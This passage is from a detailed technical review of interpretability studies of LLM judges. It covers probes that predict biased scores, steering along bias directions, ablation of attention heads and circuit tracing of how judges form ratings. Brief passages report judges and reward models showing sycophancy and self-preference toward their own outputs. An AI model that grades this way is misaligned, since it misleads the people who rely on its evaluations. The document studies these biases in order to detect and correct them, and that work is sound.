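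The paper reports no trained text classifier. The simplest would be a logistic regression on word frequencies, usually weighted by TF-IDF, which emphasises words that are rare in the collection. It would probably recognise "raw AI output" or "known extremist" after a few examples and could learn how often each phrase goes with a lower score.

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026), a similar study, shows how much training can matter. It uses 155 purpose-built sets of physics problems, each with four versions that differ only in an irrelevant detail. One problem gives an object's mass and speed, asks for its kinetic energy and also mentions the laboratory's floor area. Qwen2.5-7B gives the correct answer, 36 joules, in all four versions, but the probability it assigns to that answer falls by almost two thirds when the floor area grows from 10 to 80 square metres. The paper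 calls a set sensitive if the probability falls by a factor of at least 1.65 between the first version and any other, and it tries to predict sensitivity before the model answers.

A probe on the activations predicted lowered scores with an AUC of 0.760, while a language model given a prompt and no training had 0.480, slightly worse than guessing. That comparison alone would overstate the advantage of using activations, because a trained TF-IDF classifier reached 0.651, which cuts the probe's lead from 0.28 to 0.11. A classifier trained on the model's uncertainty about its next token reached 0.727, which was too close to the probe's AUC to establish that the probe was better.

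*Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that decide whether to act or abstain, also compared activation probes with a trained TF-IDF classifier. The probes were only modestly better before the model had written any reasoning but substantially better afterward, presumably because the model formed its decision while reasoning. Xu and colleagues read activations from a judge that gives only a number, so their setup resembles the pre-reasoning case, in which the text classifier does relatively well.

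### How much the cue type could predict

A still simpler baseline would predict based only on which of the seven cues an input contains. The paper doesn't report this baseline either, but its results suggest it would do well. The average loss is 1.56 points for the majority note and 0.07 for emotional wording, so a predictor that ranked every input with a majority note above every input with emotional wording would usually be right, even without any information about the individual answers.

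The paper doesn't give the share of lowered scores for each cue, so the AUC of the baseline, which ranks inputs by cue type alone, is unknown. Invented shares that fit the average losses give a rough idea of it. In this example, the majority note lowers 80% of scores, the author's identity 60%, missing citations 50%, terser wording and the "raw AI output" note 45% each, the "GPT-2" label 30% and emotional wording 10%. The baseline's AUC is then 0.73. The paper doesn't specify whether the fair cases include unaltered answers. Including one unaltered answer for every seven altered ones raises the AUC to 0.78, because unaltered answers are easy to rank.

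Both figures are below the linear predictor's 0.85, so the activations may well contain information about individual answers. But its margin over them would be much smaller than the gap between 0.63 and 0.85. The effect of most cues also varies with the subject, so a baseline that used both the cue and the subject would do better still.

The physics study includes the kind of check that is missing here, comparing sets only with others that have the same type of irrelevant detail. The share of sensitive sets is 34% for an unneeded quantity, 53% for a distractor in the same units as the answer, and 100% for the same quantity restated in other units. On 15 new sets, a probe with fixed weights had an AUC of 0.820, which fell to between 0.67 and 0.69 when Mishra and colleagues compared sets only within each type. Fifteen sets are too few for a precise estimate, but the drop is what one would expect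 if the probe gets much of its accuracy by recognising the type of detail.

Another missing baseline is the judge's own score. The activations just before the score must largely determine it, and a 3 is more likely than an 8 to have been lowered, so a predictor can gain accuracy by reading the coming score from the activations. An evaluator will see that score anyway a moment later.

Shaik and colleagues addressed the same kind of problem for position bias. They compared cases where the judge's choice reversed after a swap with only those unreversed cases that had the same first choice, so the probe could not use that choice to tell them apart. The AUC for Qwen3-8B fell from 0.850 to 0.785, while the other three judges lost less than 0.02. The probe's lead over the predictor without activations grew to 0.11–0.13. For lowered scores, the corresponding test would compare only inputs that received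 the same score.

### What the average precision means

Xu and colleagues also report average precision, and the linear predictor's 0.977 looks better than any of the AUCs. To compute average precision, one chooses a positive class and ranks the items from most to least likely to belong to it. For each positive item, one finds the share of positives among the items ranked up to and including it, and then averages these shares. In the earlier example, the three distorted verdicts have predictions of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the two sound ones have 0.5 and 0.2. If the distorted verdicts are the positive class, the shares are 1, 1 and 3/4, and the average precision is 0.92. If the sound verdicts are the positive class, the ranking is reversed, the shares are 1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. The AUC is 0.83 in both cases.

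A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the positive class's share of the items, so even a poor predictor gets a high figure when that class is common. The paper codes fair scores as the positive class, so its average precision of 0.977 measures how reliably the predictor finds fair scores. It is little guide to how many of the predictor's warnings of lowered scores would be right.

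We can estimate how common the positive class is from the text detector's results. The detector ranks inputs poorly, with an AUC of 0.633, but its average precision is 0.937. If its predictions for both classes follow bell curves of equal width, about 90% of the inputs must be positive. The trees' results fit the same share. Elsewhere the paper gives a class imbalance of about 1 to 3, but with 75% positives the text detector's average precision would be only about 0.83.

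The average score loss makes a 90% share of fair scores even harder to accept. On the test questions, unfavourable cues lower Llama's mean score by 0.85 points. If only one input in ten had a lowered score, those scores would have to fall by more than 7 points on average to produce that drop, which is impossible because the unaltered answers average 5.7 on a scale that starts at 1. The coding may be the reverse of what the paper describes, with nine in ten inputs having a lowered score, but that is hard to reconcile with average losses of only 0.38 points for the "GPT-2" label and 0.07 for emotional wording. At least one of the reported details must be wrong or incomplete.

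The AUCs don't depend on how common each class is, so they may be sound, but an evaluator should disregard the average precision. For example, if 10% of scores were lowered, a ranking with the linear predictor's AUC of 0.82 on unseen benchmarks would have an average precision of about 0.97 for fair scores and only about 0.4 for lowered ones.

Shaik and colleagues treat reversed verdicts, the rarer outcome, as the positive class and report how often they occur. Their probe for Qwen3-8B had almost the same AUC on two benchmarks, 0.850 on JudgeBench and 0.853 on MT-Bench. Its average precision was 0.75 on JudgeBench, where 37% of the verdicts reversed, and 0.53 on MT-Bench, where 17% did.

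### Conditions the tests leave out

The predictor was trained on every cue that appears in the test set. An unfamiliar cue might move the activations in a different direction, and even a reworded note might be harder to recognise. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026), a study of probes for errors in a model's input, checks for this kind of problem by training the probe on four types of error and testing it on the fifth, leaving out each type in turn. Xu and colleagues could do the same for their seven cues with data they already have. Their predictor also doesn't forecast raised scores, such as those that follow the note about careful revision.

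Naturally occurring bias is a bigger gap in the evidence. Real answers vary in how wordy or confident they are, and few contain a cue as strong as a note about a known extremist. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) argues, for demographic bias, that a linear probe's performance depends partly on how many inputs carry any evidence of the bias and how many examples the probe is trained on. If that holds for judges, results from a dataset with strong planted cues may overstate how well a probe works on ordinary answers.

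No independent group appears to have repeated Xu and colleagues' experiment since it came out in July 2026. The closest comparison is the study of position bias, which uses ordinary pairs of answers and adds nothing to them. Every pair has an order, so a probe can't benefit from recognising which cue is present. For Llama-3.1-8B, the position probe's AUC was 0.62 on JudgeBench and 0.73 on MT-Bench, well below the 0.82 to 0.87 for lowered scores. The two tasks differ in other ways, and the position probe had only 534 training pairs, but the lower figures are probably a better guide to what a probe achieves without planted cues.

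Such predictors are mostly untested on judges that reason before scoring. Shaik and colleagues asked their judges for brief reasoning and took the activations afterwards, but they limited each output to 256 tokens and switched off the longer reasoning mode of the Qwen models. Xu and colleagues tested their predictor only on scores given without reasoning. The *Why2Speak* result suggests that reasoning could make prediction easier for a probe that reads the activations at the end of the reasoning, but it doesn't suggest the same for a probe that must give a warning before the reasoning starts.

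The accuracy figures also come from a single judge with 8 billion parameters. Xu and colleagues also read the activations of Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B but don't report outcome predictions for either. Lowered scores may be harder to predict for stronger judges. The same cues changed GPT-4.1's scores less than half as much as Llama's, so a predictor would have fewer and smaller drops to learn from.

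Access to evidence doesn't always protect a judge from bias. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge with access to the computer environment that had to check whether a database migration had succeeded. It confirmed that all 200 rows had arrived and gave a score of 0.99. When given a false note from an "expert" who had supposedly screened the work, the judge again confirmed all 200 rows but lowered the score to 0.70 and failed the run. A predictor for such a judge would need to read activations from a long series of actions, but Xu and colleagues' method uses only the last token of a single prompt.

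## What do biased inputs look like in a judge's activations?

The linear predictor can work on unfamiliar benchmarks only if a cue changes the activations similarly across questions. In Xu and colleagues' explanation, unaltered answers occupy a compact region of activation space, and each kind of cue moves inputs out of that region along a few directions of its own. Most of the measurements come from layer 25 of Llama-3.1-8B, a little over three quarters of the way through the model.

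### The cluster of unaltered answers

The researchers use multidimensional scaling (MDS) to plot the 4,096-dimensional activations in two dimensions, keeping the distances between points as close as possible to the originals. Their main map contains unaltered answers and four kinds of altered ones: those with the unfavourable note about majority opinion, the unfavourable note about the author's identity, or the favourable note about revision, and those rewritten in a scholarly tone. The unaltered answers form a tight cluster, and most of the altered ones lie far from it, whether the cue is favourable or unfavourable. Similar maps of the unfavourable cues at layers 5, 15 and 25 show the same pattern, with a small group of altered answers near the cluster.

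When the points are coloured by benchmark or by score, the colours don't match the clusters. Xu and colleagues conclude that the map shows bias and not topic or score, but it could simply show which inputs contain a cue. The majority note sharply lowers Llama's scores, the revision note raises them, and scholarly wording hardly changes them. Yet all three move inputs far from the cluster, which would be unexpected if distance reflected the effect on the score. The predictors' results also fit this explanation, since detecting a cue was much easier than predicting a lowered score.

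The colours aren't enough to answer the question, because they show the score and not how much the cue changed it. An answer whose score fell from 8 to 5 has the same colour as one that scored 5 both with and without the cue. A map coloured by the change in score would be a better test, and would also show whether the altered answers near the cluster are the ones whose scores stayed the same.

At layer 25, 81% of the inputs with unfavourable cues have a larger Mahalanobis distance from the average unaltered answer than 90% of the unaltered answers do. If the cues had no effect, we would expect about 10%. However, the covariance matrix used to calculate this distance comes from the same unaltered answers, and a matrix fitted closely to one set of data makes any new input look unusual. This distortion could be large because there are barely more answers than dimensions. The right comparison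 would use unaltered answers left out of the estimate.

The paper also describes a second kind of map, based on the principal components of the activations, in two conflicting ways. In the appendix, the altered answers are displaced from a tight cluster, as on the MDS map. In the main text, unaltered, favourable and unfavourable inputs are mixed together along components that hold more than 80% of the variance. The appendix plot seems to include only altered answers whose scores moved by at least 2 points, which might explain the difference. But the MDS map would still be puzzling, because classical MDS with ordinary distances produces exactly the same map as principal components, so inputs that mix on one should mix on the other.

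It is therefore unclear how large the displacement is compared with the ordinary variation between answers. A probe can work even if the displacement is relatively small, because it can use a direction in which the activations vary little, as long as the cue shifts them consistently along it.

### Direction and size

Xu and colleagues also compared the length of the activations, ‖h‖ (the square root of the sum of their squares). Unfavourable cues changed the average length by less than 2% at every layer below the last, and these differences were not statistically significant. At the last layer, the difference was 3.5% and detectable. They conclude that bias lies in the direction of the displacement, not its magnitude.

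The measurement supports only the narrower claim that a cue barely changes the length of the activations. An activation vector can change a lot while keeping the same length. For example, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, but they are 1.41 apart. In 4,096 dimensions, a random shift is almost perpendicular to the original activation, and a perpendicular shift one fifth as long as the activation increases its length by only 2%.

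The distance between the two members of a pair, ‖h(x_cue) − h(x_base)‖, would show how far a cue moves an input. This distance probably matters because, in the researchers' explanation of the outcome predictor, a score falls only when the input moves far enough along the bias direction. Activation length alone would therefore be a poor warning sign, but the size of the shift could still be informative.

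### A few dimensions per cue

The same cue does not move every answer in exactly the same way. To measure this variation, the researchers computed the principal components of the differences h(x_cue) − h(x_base) at layer 25, using only pairs whose score moved by at least 2 points. They report how much of the variation the leading components hold for five cues:

| Cue | First component | First three | First five | First ten |
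|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion, unfavourable | 47% | 79% | 89% | 95% |
| Revision, favourable | 44% | 76% | 87% | 94% |
| Author's identity, unfavourable | 44% | 75% | 87% | 94% |
| Authority, unfavourable | 42% | 73% | 86% | 94% |
| Tone, unfavourable | 39% | 71% | 84% | 92% |

If the differences varied equally in every direction, five components out of 4,096 would account for about 0.1% of the variation. Xu and colleagues infer that each cue has a bias subspace of three to five dimensions, and they call its main axis "the bias direction" for short.

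An even spread is a weak baseline, though, because a language model's activations are rarely spread evenly. According to the main text, the leading components of the raw activations also hold more than 80% of their variance, so the concentration may be as much a property of layer 25 as of bias. The differences in activations between two neutral wordings of the same answer would be a better baseline.

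The way the researchers made the cues probably also helps concentrate the variation. The first three cues in the table add almost the same sentence to every answer. A language model worked the last two into each answer separately, and their variation is slightly more spread out. The differences are only a few percentage points, but they are in the direction we would expect if repeating one sentence caused part of the concentration.

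These percentages describe how individual shifts differ from the average shift, which the researchers subtracted first. The average shift points in almost the same direction as the first component, so the subspace contains most of it.

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, studied 64 open-weight models that grade answers and also found low-dimensional structure. They measure effective rank with the participation ratio,

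(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th component. Two equal components give a value of 2, and one dominant component gives a value near 1. They report an effective rank of roughly 2 to 4 for the part of a judge's internal state that its output exposes. The percentages in the table imply at most about 3.6 for the majority note and 4.7 for emotional wording. The two studies measure different things, one the judges' scoring in general and the other the shifts that a cue produces. Similar values in both suggest that a handful of dimensions is common in judges and is not a sign of bias in itself.

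### How much of the separation comes from the method

The two families of estimation methods produce directions that partly agree, with cosine similarities of 0.55 to 0.65 between families. This agreement is part of the evidence for a real axis. However, squaring the cosine gives the share of one vector's squared length that lies along the other, and that share is only 30% to 42%.

The two families of methods share data, because the boundary methods take their biased group from the same pairs that supply the differences. That overlap alone would produce some agreement between the families, although Xu and colleagues describe them as converging without a shared training signal.

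For the boundary methods, the researchers also keep only the biased inputs that lie unusually far from the unaltered ones. This inflates any figure for how well a boundary separates the filtered group from the unaltered answers. About 100 of 1,000 new unaltered answers would pass the same filter, and they would stand out from the rest even though none contains a cue. The inflation may be modest at layer 25, where 81% of the biased inputs pass. The filter matters more in early layers, where most of them fail.

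The researchers respond that they also tested the directions on inputs that weren't used to find them. The outcome predictor still worked on three benchmarks that were excluded entirely, and steering on held-out pairs kept more than 80% of its effect. The predictor is the better test because its inputs include cues that left the score unchanged, whereas the held-out pairs for steering all come from the set with large score drops.

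This is good evidence that the directions don't only fit noise in the training pairs. But the separation figures still describe a selected group. The result also doesn't show that prediction depends on these particular directions, because the principal components of ordinary answers predicted lowered scores almost as well.

### Do different cues share a direction?

To compare cues, Xu and colleagues map the differences in activations within pairs instead of the activations themselves. The differences for the favourable revision note and the unfavourable identity note overlap at layer 5, separate clearly by layer 15 and form distinct groups at layer 25. Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B show the same progression. Some separation is expected, since one note tends to raise the score and the other to lower it. The unfavourable majority and identity notes are a more informative comparison because both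 lower the score, and they also move apart in later layers.

But a note about reviewers and a note about an extremist mean different things, so the groups may separate by meaning rather than by effect on the grade. Comparing two wordings of the majority note would help show which. If they also formed separate groups, the map would mainly reflect the text of the notes.

Steering provides indirect evidence of how far the cues overlap. At the same layer and strength, a cue's own direction moved the scores the most, another cue's direction moved them less, and a random direction moved them the least. The cues therefore seem to have both a shared component and one specific to each.

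The common part could be a general representation of low quality. The researchers reject this explanation because the shift lies away from the components with the most variance. Their argument assumes that quality is one of the main ways activations vary, which may be false, since differences in topic could easily be larger.

Earlier work makes a general direction plausible. In *What Do Llamas Really Think?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear probe to predict which of two words a language model would call more positive, using harmless pairs such as "happy" and "sad". When they applied the probe to countries, using activations from Mistral, a small open model, it ranked European countries above African ones, although the model declined to answer questions comparing them. A direction learned from one subject thus gave systematic preferences in another. An unfavourable note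 might move an answer's activations along a similar direction. Xu and colleagues' benchmarks have known correct answers, so one could compare the bias directions with the direction that separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

### Do different models share a direction?

Llama, Qwen and Gemma have different numbers of activations per layer, and even two models of equal width would have no reason to use the same coordinates. Xu and colleagues therefore have to translate before they can compare. They first project each model's activations at random onto 1,024 dimensions. They then take 500 questions that all three models split into the same tokens and rotate the three sets of unaltered activations until they match as closely as possible, a method known as Procrustes alignment. Finally, they apply the same projection and rotation to each model's logistic regression direction and compute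 the cosine similarities:

| Cue | Llama and Qwen | Qwen and Gemma | Llama and Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision, favourable | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Majority opinion, unfavourable | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Authority, unfavourable | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.47 |

Random directions would average zero with a standard deviation of about 0.03, so chance can't explain these values. The researchers interpret them as partial transfer, meaning that the models share part of the structure and a correction built for one would probably work on another, but less well.

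Random directions are again a lenient baseline. The alignment is designed to match the main ways the models' activations vary, so many directions with a common meaning would agree somewhat after it. It would be more convincing if Llama's majority direction resembled Qwen's majority direction more than Qwen's authority direction, but the comparison covers only the same cue in both models.

Other features of the procedure probably make the agreement look too low. Five hundred questions can determine the rotation in at most 500 of the 1,024 dimensions, which leaves the rest arbitrary. The researchers also use layer 25 in every model, which is 78% of the way through Llama's 32 layers but only 52% of the way through Gemma's 48. Llama and Gemma, the pair with the largest gap in relative depth, have the lowest similarity for every cue, but three models are too few to show that depth is the reason.

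Evidence from more judges supports this for length bias. Mukherjee and Sitaram found a length direction by training a linear probe to predict length from a judge's activations. Removing that direction changed their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight bias the other way, so a linear representation of length accounts for most of the effect. Directions from one judge also shifted another judge's scores. The researchers conclude that judges share the geometry of the bias, although each encodes it in its own coordinates.

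Judges with similar internal geometry can still have different preferences. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models and found that an older one favoured wordy correct answers, while several newer ones penalised them. The newer models' developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

Judges also resemble one another in the scores they give. In *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) compared the scores of 42 judges, treated as vectors, with human scores in eight languages. On subjective criteria, the judges agreed with one another as much as people did, but they agreed with people only 58% to 66% as much as people agreed with one another. Combining several judges brought the result closer to the judges' common axis, not to the human one, so averaging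 judges' scores won't remove a bias they share.

### Biases that may not fit one direction

All seven of Xu and colleagues' cues can be introduced by editing an answer. Other biases may have a more complex geometry. Fein and colleagues took the average difference between a reward model's activations for short and long versions of the same correct mathematics answer, about 170 and nearly 480 words. Removing that single direction greatly reduced the length bias. The same approach worked for biases involving position and expressions of uncertainty.

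The linear correction worked poorly for sycophancy (favoring answers that agree with the user) and for favoring the writing style of particular models. The researchers suspect that these features are correlated with real quality and with one another, so removing one direction diverts the bias instead of eliminating it. They present their grouping as a record of which biases a linear correction can reduce, and don't claim to know the true geometry.

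Self-preference is harder to interpret. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had Llama-3.1-8B choose between its own news summaries and those of GPT-3.5, while three other models decided which summary was better. A direction computed from average differences between biased and unbiased choices reversed 97% of Llama's unjustified choices of its own summary. It also reversed 87% to 93% of the justified ones, but only 20% to 23% of the correct choices of GPT-3.5's summary. The researchers infer that self-preference involves several directions or a nonlinear representation. A simpler explanation would produce the same pattern: the direction may represent choosing the other model's summary, regardless of which is better.

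The examples used to find such a direction may also be misleading. According to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026), much of the measured self-preference comes from judges that are unsure which answer is right. Controlling for the judge's ability reduced measured self-preference by almost 99% on the mathematics benchmark MATH500, but seven of eleven models still showed a significant preference on MMLU. A direction fitted to examples without this control could therefore represent the question's difficulty more than the judge's preference for its own work.

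## Do these activation patterns cause the biased scores?

A probe may find information in a judge's activations that the judge never uses when it chooses a score. Mukherjee and Sitaram therefore keep three claims apart:

- Decodability: a probe can predict something, such as which answer people prefer, from the activations.
- Causal influence: changing the activations changes the verdict. Researchers test this by intervening during a run. They can add a direction (steering), remove a direction or switch off a component (ablation), or copy in activations from another run (patching).
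- Causal use: the judge relied on this particular information to reach its own verdict.

There is evidence that biased scores can be predicted from a judge's activations and that intervening on those activations can change its verdict. Whether the judge uses the patterns a probe detects when it produces biased scores remains open. Across 39 judges, there was no detectable correlation (0.06) between how early in the model an intervention could change the verdict and how much a probe improved on that verdict.

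*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (Haldar, Cho and colleagues, 2026) gives another example of the gap between what can be decoded from a model's activations and what the model uses. It examines Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 as they score summaries. A sparse autoencoder rewrote the activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once, and probes predicted expert ratings from those features. The probes usually agreed with the experts better than the judge's own scores did. If the judge had fully used the same information, its scores would presumably have agreed just as well.

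The bias predictors described so far show only that scoring bias can be decoded from the judge's activations. The main test of whether those activations affect the bias is a set of steering experiments on Llama-3.1-8B.

### How the steering test works

Xu and colleagues add a multiple of a cue's bias direction to the activation at one layer,

h′ = h + αv,

and let the remaining layers run as usual. Since v has length 1, the strength α is the distance that the activation moves. In the earlier toy example, steering (2, 2) along the direction (0.949, 0.316) with a strength of 3 gives (4.85, 2.95) and raises the projection from 2.53 to 5.53. If the direction influences the score, adding it to an unaltered answer should lower the score as the cue does. Subtracting it from an answer with the cue should bring the score back up.

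The researchers measure the effect with the Wasserstein distance between two sets of scores. For sets of equal size, this means sorting both, pairing the scores in order, and averaging the gaps. Suppose three answers score 5, 6 and 8 before steering and 4, 6 and 6 afterwards. The gaps are 1, 0 and 2, so the distance is 1 point. When all scores move in the same direction, the distance equals the change in the mean. But the distance ignores which answer received which score, so it would be zero if steering only swapped a good answer's 8 with a bad answer's 3.

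To limit such scrambling, the researchers accept a steering strength only if at least 93% of the outputs are still valid scores and the steered scores preserve the original ranking of the answers at least as well as a written version of the cue does. Stronger steering generally moves the scores further, so their search selects roughly the highest strength that meets both conditions. The results therefore show the largest effect a direction can have within these limits, which may be larger than its effect when the judge reads a real note.

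### Adding the direction to unaltered answers

The table shows the best result for each cue, measured as the Wasserstein distance, in points, from the scores of the unaltered answers. Results for another cue's direction are averages over three other cues, and results for random directions are averages over five random directions.

| Cue | Cue written into the answer | Cue's own direction | Another cue's direction | Random direction |
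|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion, unfavourable | 1.66 | 3.43 | 1.38 | 0.31 |
| Author's identity, unfavourable | 1.45 | 2.65 | 1.04 | 0.28 |
| Authority, unfavourable | 0.78 | 1.62 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| Length, terser wording | 0.61 | 1.46 | not tested | 0.19 |
| Revision, unfavourable | 0.59 | 1.13 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Revision, favourable | 0.38 | 0.85 | not tested | 0.14 |

A cue's own direction was 5.9 to 11.1 times as strong as random directions with the same layer and strength. The scores therefore don't shift this much under just any push. (The 0.38 for the favourable revision note looks wrong. The paper's other results imply that this note raised the mean score on the test questions by about 0.8 points, and the Wasserstein distance can't be smaller than the change in the mean.)

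Steering also moved the scores about twice as far as the written cue did. When Xu and colleagues searched for stronger written cues under the same limit on scrambling, steering still moved the scores 45% to 60% further. They count this as an advantage, but it makes the cause harder to establish, because pushing the activations further than a real note does may have effects that the note doesn't. A closer test would move the activations for an unaltered answer exactly as far along the direction as the note moves them, then check whether the score falls by the same amount. The paper doesn't report how far the notes move the activations, so we can't compare that distance with the steering strength of 75.75 that produced the 3.43-point shift.

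A random direction is also an easy baseline to beat, because it is almost perpendicular to anything that affects the score. The researchers acknowledge this, so they also tried other cues' directions. These were less than half as strong as the cue's own direction but 2.8 to 4.5 times as strong as random ones.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem for a shared component and a cue-specific one. If this test used unaltered answers, as the other additions did, the input contained no cue for any direction to match. However, the researchers had chosen the strength to suit the cue's own direction. The comparison for authority is also uneven, because the 1.62 comes from a logistic regression direction at layer 30, whereas the test of other cues' directions used principal components at layer 31. The best principal-component result for authority was 0.84, not far above the 0.71 for other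 cues.

The choice of layer is a more basic problem. For five of the six cues, the strongest result comes from layer 31, the last layer, whose activations feed directly into the choice of score. The two answers in each training pair had scores at least 2 points apart, so the difference between their activations at this layer has to include the difference between choosing, say, a 6 and choosing a 4. Adding that difference to another answer's activations lowers its score almost by construction, whatever caused the original drop.

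Earlier layers provide better evidence because much of the computation happens after them. At layer 15, the logistic regression direction for majority opinion moved the scores by 1.74 points. At layer 7, the geometric median direction moved them by 1.33 points with a strength of only 5. According to the main text, random directions had far weaker effects at every layer, but the published figures cover only the strongest setting for each cue.

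### Subtracting it from answers with a cue

For the reverse test, the researchers report the share of the distortion that steering removes:

1 − W(after) / W(before),

where each W is the distance from the scores that the same answers received without the cue. If a cue moves the scores 2 points from the originals and steering brings them back to within 0.8, the share is 60%. The best directions removed 62% of the distortion from missing citations, 61% from the unfavourable majority note and 52% from the "raw AI output" note.

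The researchers calculated these figures on the same pairs they used to find the directions. When they found each direction on four fifths of the pairs and tested it on the rest, the shares were 54%, 51% and 45%. Under a stricter limit on scrambling, which required a rank correlation of at least 0.85 with the original scores, the shares were 42%, 38% and 45%. The effect is weaker under both checks, but it remains when the directions are tested on pairs that weren't used to find them.

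A good deal of distortion remains even in the best case. Every answer in this test had lost at least 2 points, so removing 61% still leaves the scores at least 0.78 points from the originals. The rank correlation for the majority note was only 0.67, which means that many answers did not get their own scores back. Rewriting did much worse. A language model with instructions to neutralise the answer removed 9% to 15% of the distortion. (Deleting the note would restore the original score exactly, but an evaluator would not know what to delete.)

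The selection of answers is a greater weakness than the incomplete recovery. All the selected answers had lost points, so subtracting any direction would bring their scores closer to the original ones if it raised scores in general. The published figures for random directions and other cues' directions cover only addition, so they can't rule this out. The paper also doesn't report what subtraction does to a poor answer that deserves its score of 3.

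Xu and colleagues claim that the direction is sufficient to control biased scoring, not that it is the judge's only pathway. The results support this claim, since shifting the activation along the direction changes the score. But a real note could still lower the score mostly through another pathway. One could test this by letting the judge read the note while holding the activation's projection onto the direction at its value for the unaltered answer, then measuring how much of the penalty remains. Subtracting a fixed amount from every input is not equivalent, because it corrects some answers too much and others too little.

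### Removing parts of the computation

Mukherjee and Sitaram come closer to such a test. They removed the parts of 41 open judges that seemed to carry a bias. Some of these parts were attention heads, which bring in information from other tokens. Switching off the heads ranked highest for position bias reduced that bias by 33% to 54%, while switching off random heads reduced it by about 3%. Switching off heads selected on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others, so their role is not limited to one set of questions. But roughly half of the bias or more usually remained, so other parts of the judge must produce it.

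For length bias, they removed a direction instead of heads:

h′ = h − (h·u)u,

where u is the length direction. The operation sets the projection on u to zero and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. In the toy example, it turns (2, 2) into (−0.40, 1.20). This is the intervention that changed the length bias from 0.41 to −0.11. It is stronger evidence about ordinary grading than steering is, because the judge reads real answers with nothing exaggerated, and the preference for length disappears when the information about length does.

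However, agreement with human labels stayed the same. A judge that no longer favours long answers may make different mistakes instead of favouring better answers. Steering along bias directions also reversed the verdict in about 67% of cases, but the paper does not report how often random directions did so.

Each intervention requires a new run of the model, so researchers often use direct logit attribution instead, which takes less compute. It calculates how much each component's output adds directly to the model's preference for one verdict over another. Across the 41 judges, attribution scores had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of switching the components off. Attribution peaked at layer 30, while the effect of switching components off peaked at layer 18.

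The reason is that 82% of the biased effect was indirect, meaning that a component changed the verdict by changing what later components computed. Suppose a head in an early layer moves information about length to the last token. Its output may favour neither verdict, so its attribution score would be low, but switching it off could still reverse the verdict. An earlier analysis of reward models had estimated the correlation at about 0.97, but a check with random heads showed that this figure was an artefact. The corrected value is 0.32.

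The same caution applies to bias predictors. Layers 22 to 28 contribute disproportionately to the predictions of Xu and colleagues' decision trees, but that doesn't mean the bias arises in those layers.

### Where a judge forms its score

A surface cue could distort the judgment itself or only how it is converted into a score. AI judges are also inconsistent across answer formats, which is evidence that these are separate steps. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026) describe how Gemma-3-12B compared two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake. It rated their similarity 3 out of 5, but when asked for a yes or no, it answered that they were not similar.

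The researchers studied five open models on five tasks, including grammar, sentence similarity and the quality of chatbot responses. They treat a model as a network whose nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks. An edge runs from a component that sends information to a later one that receives it. For each task they use pairs of prompts of equal length that deserve different ratings, one "clean" and one "corrupted". They track the expected rating,

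EV = Σ r · P(r).

If the judge gives a probability of 0.5 to a rating of 3, 0.3 to a 4 and 0.2 to a 5, the expected rating is 3.7. The estimated importance of an edge is

(S_clean − S_corrupted) · ∇R,

where S is the sender's output and ∇R is the gradient at the receiver, which measures how much the expected rating responds to small changes there. An edge therefore gets a high value only if the sender's output differs between the two prompts and the rating is sensitive to that difference. The method, called position-aware edge attribution patching, also keeps track of tokens, so it can follow information from one sentence to another. One forward and one backward pass through the model are enough to rank all the edges.

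A gradient gives only an estimate, and the poor record of direct logit attribution is a reason not to rely on estimates alone. Feldhus and colleagues therefore checked the ranking with interventions. They ran the corrupted prompt and restored the clean values on the highest-ranked edges. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 edges recovered nearly all of the difference in expected rating, while restoring random edges recovered almost none.

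They then traced each task with two answer formats, a rating from 1 to 5 and labels such as yes and no. They call the part of the network common to both formats the latent evaluator, and different tasks share much of it, mainly in middle-to-late layers. The rest consists of a separate output branch for each format, typically made up of heads in late layers, which turns the evaluation into a token of the required format. In the grammar task on Gemma-3-12B, 3 of the 17 heads they analysed belonged to both formats, 9 only to ratings and 5 only to labels. On this account, a judge's internal evaluation of an answer can be stable while its verdicts are inconsistent across formats, because each format has its own branch.

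Setting the shared components' outputs to zero destroyed the ratings but usually harmed factual knowledge less than zeroing the same number of random components. Zeroing the shared components lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on clinical questions from 76% to 47%, while zeroing random ones lowered it to 22%. The random sets had the same numbers of heads and feed-forward blocks but apparently not in the same layers, so some may have included early layers that all later ones depend on. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy was lower after zeroing the shared components (18%) than after zeroing random ones (56%), so its evaluator is not a separate module.

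The most direct test copies the shared components' activations from a five-star rating prompt into a yes/no prompt that would otherwise produce "No". If those components carry the judgment, the answer should change to "Yes". With Qwen2.5-7B, it did so in at least 99% of cases on four of the five tasks. With Llama-3.1-8B, the judge for which Xu and colleagues report predictions, it did so in 0% to 25% of cases, depending on the task. Feldhus and colleagues attribute the low rates to output branches that don't respond to the copied pattern, partly because smaller edits along a single direction still changed the output. They acknowledge that the pattern might also depend on the format. The evidence that the judgment is independent of format is therefore strong for Qwen2.5-7B but much weaker for Llama-3.1-8B.

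Vasava and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, found that attention and feed-forward blocks have similarly separate roles in Themis and Prometheus, two open models trained specifically for grading. They inserted errors such as a wrong name or tense into news summaries, then copied activations from the run with the correct summary into the run with the faulty one. For example, if the correct summary has an expected rating of 4.2 and the faulty one 3.2, a copy that raises the faulty summary's rating to 3.9 recovers 70% of the difference. Their results show that attention in the lower half of the model carries information about the error to the last token, and feed-forward blocks in the upper half turn it into a rating.
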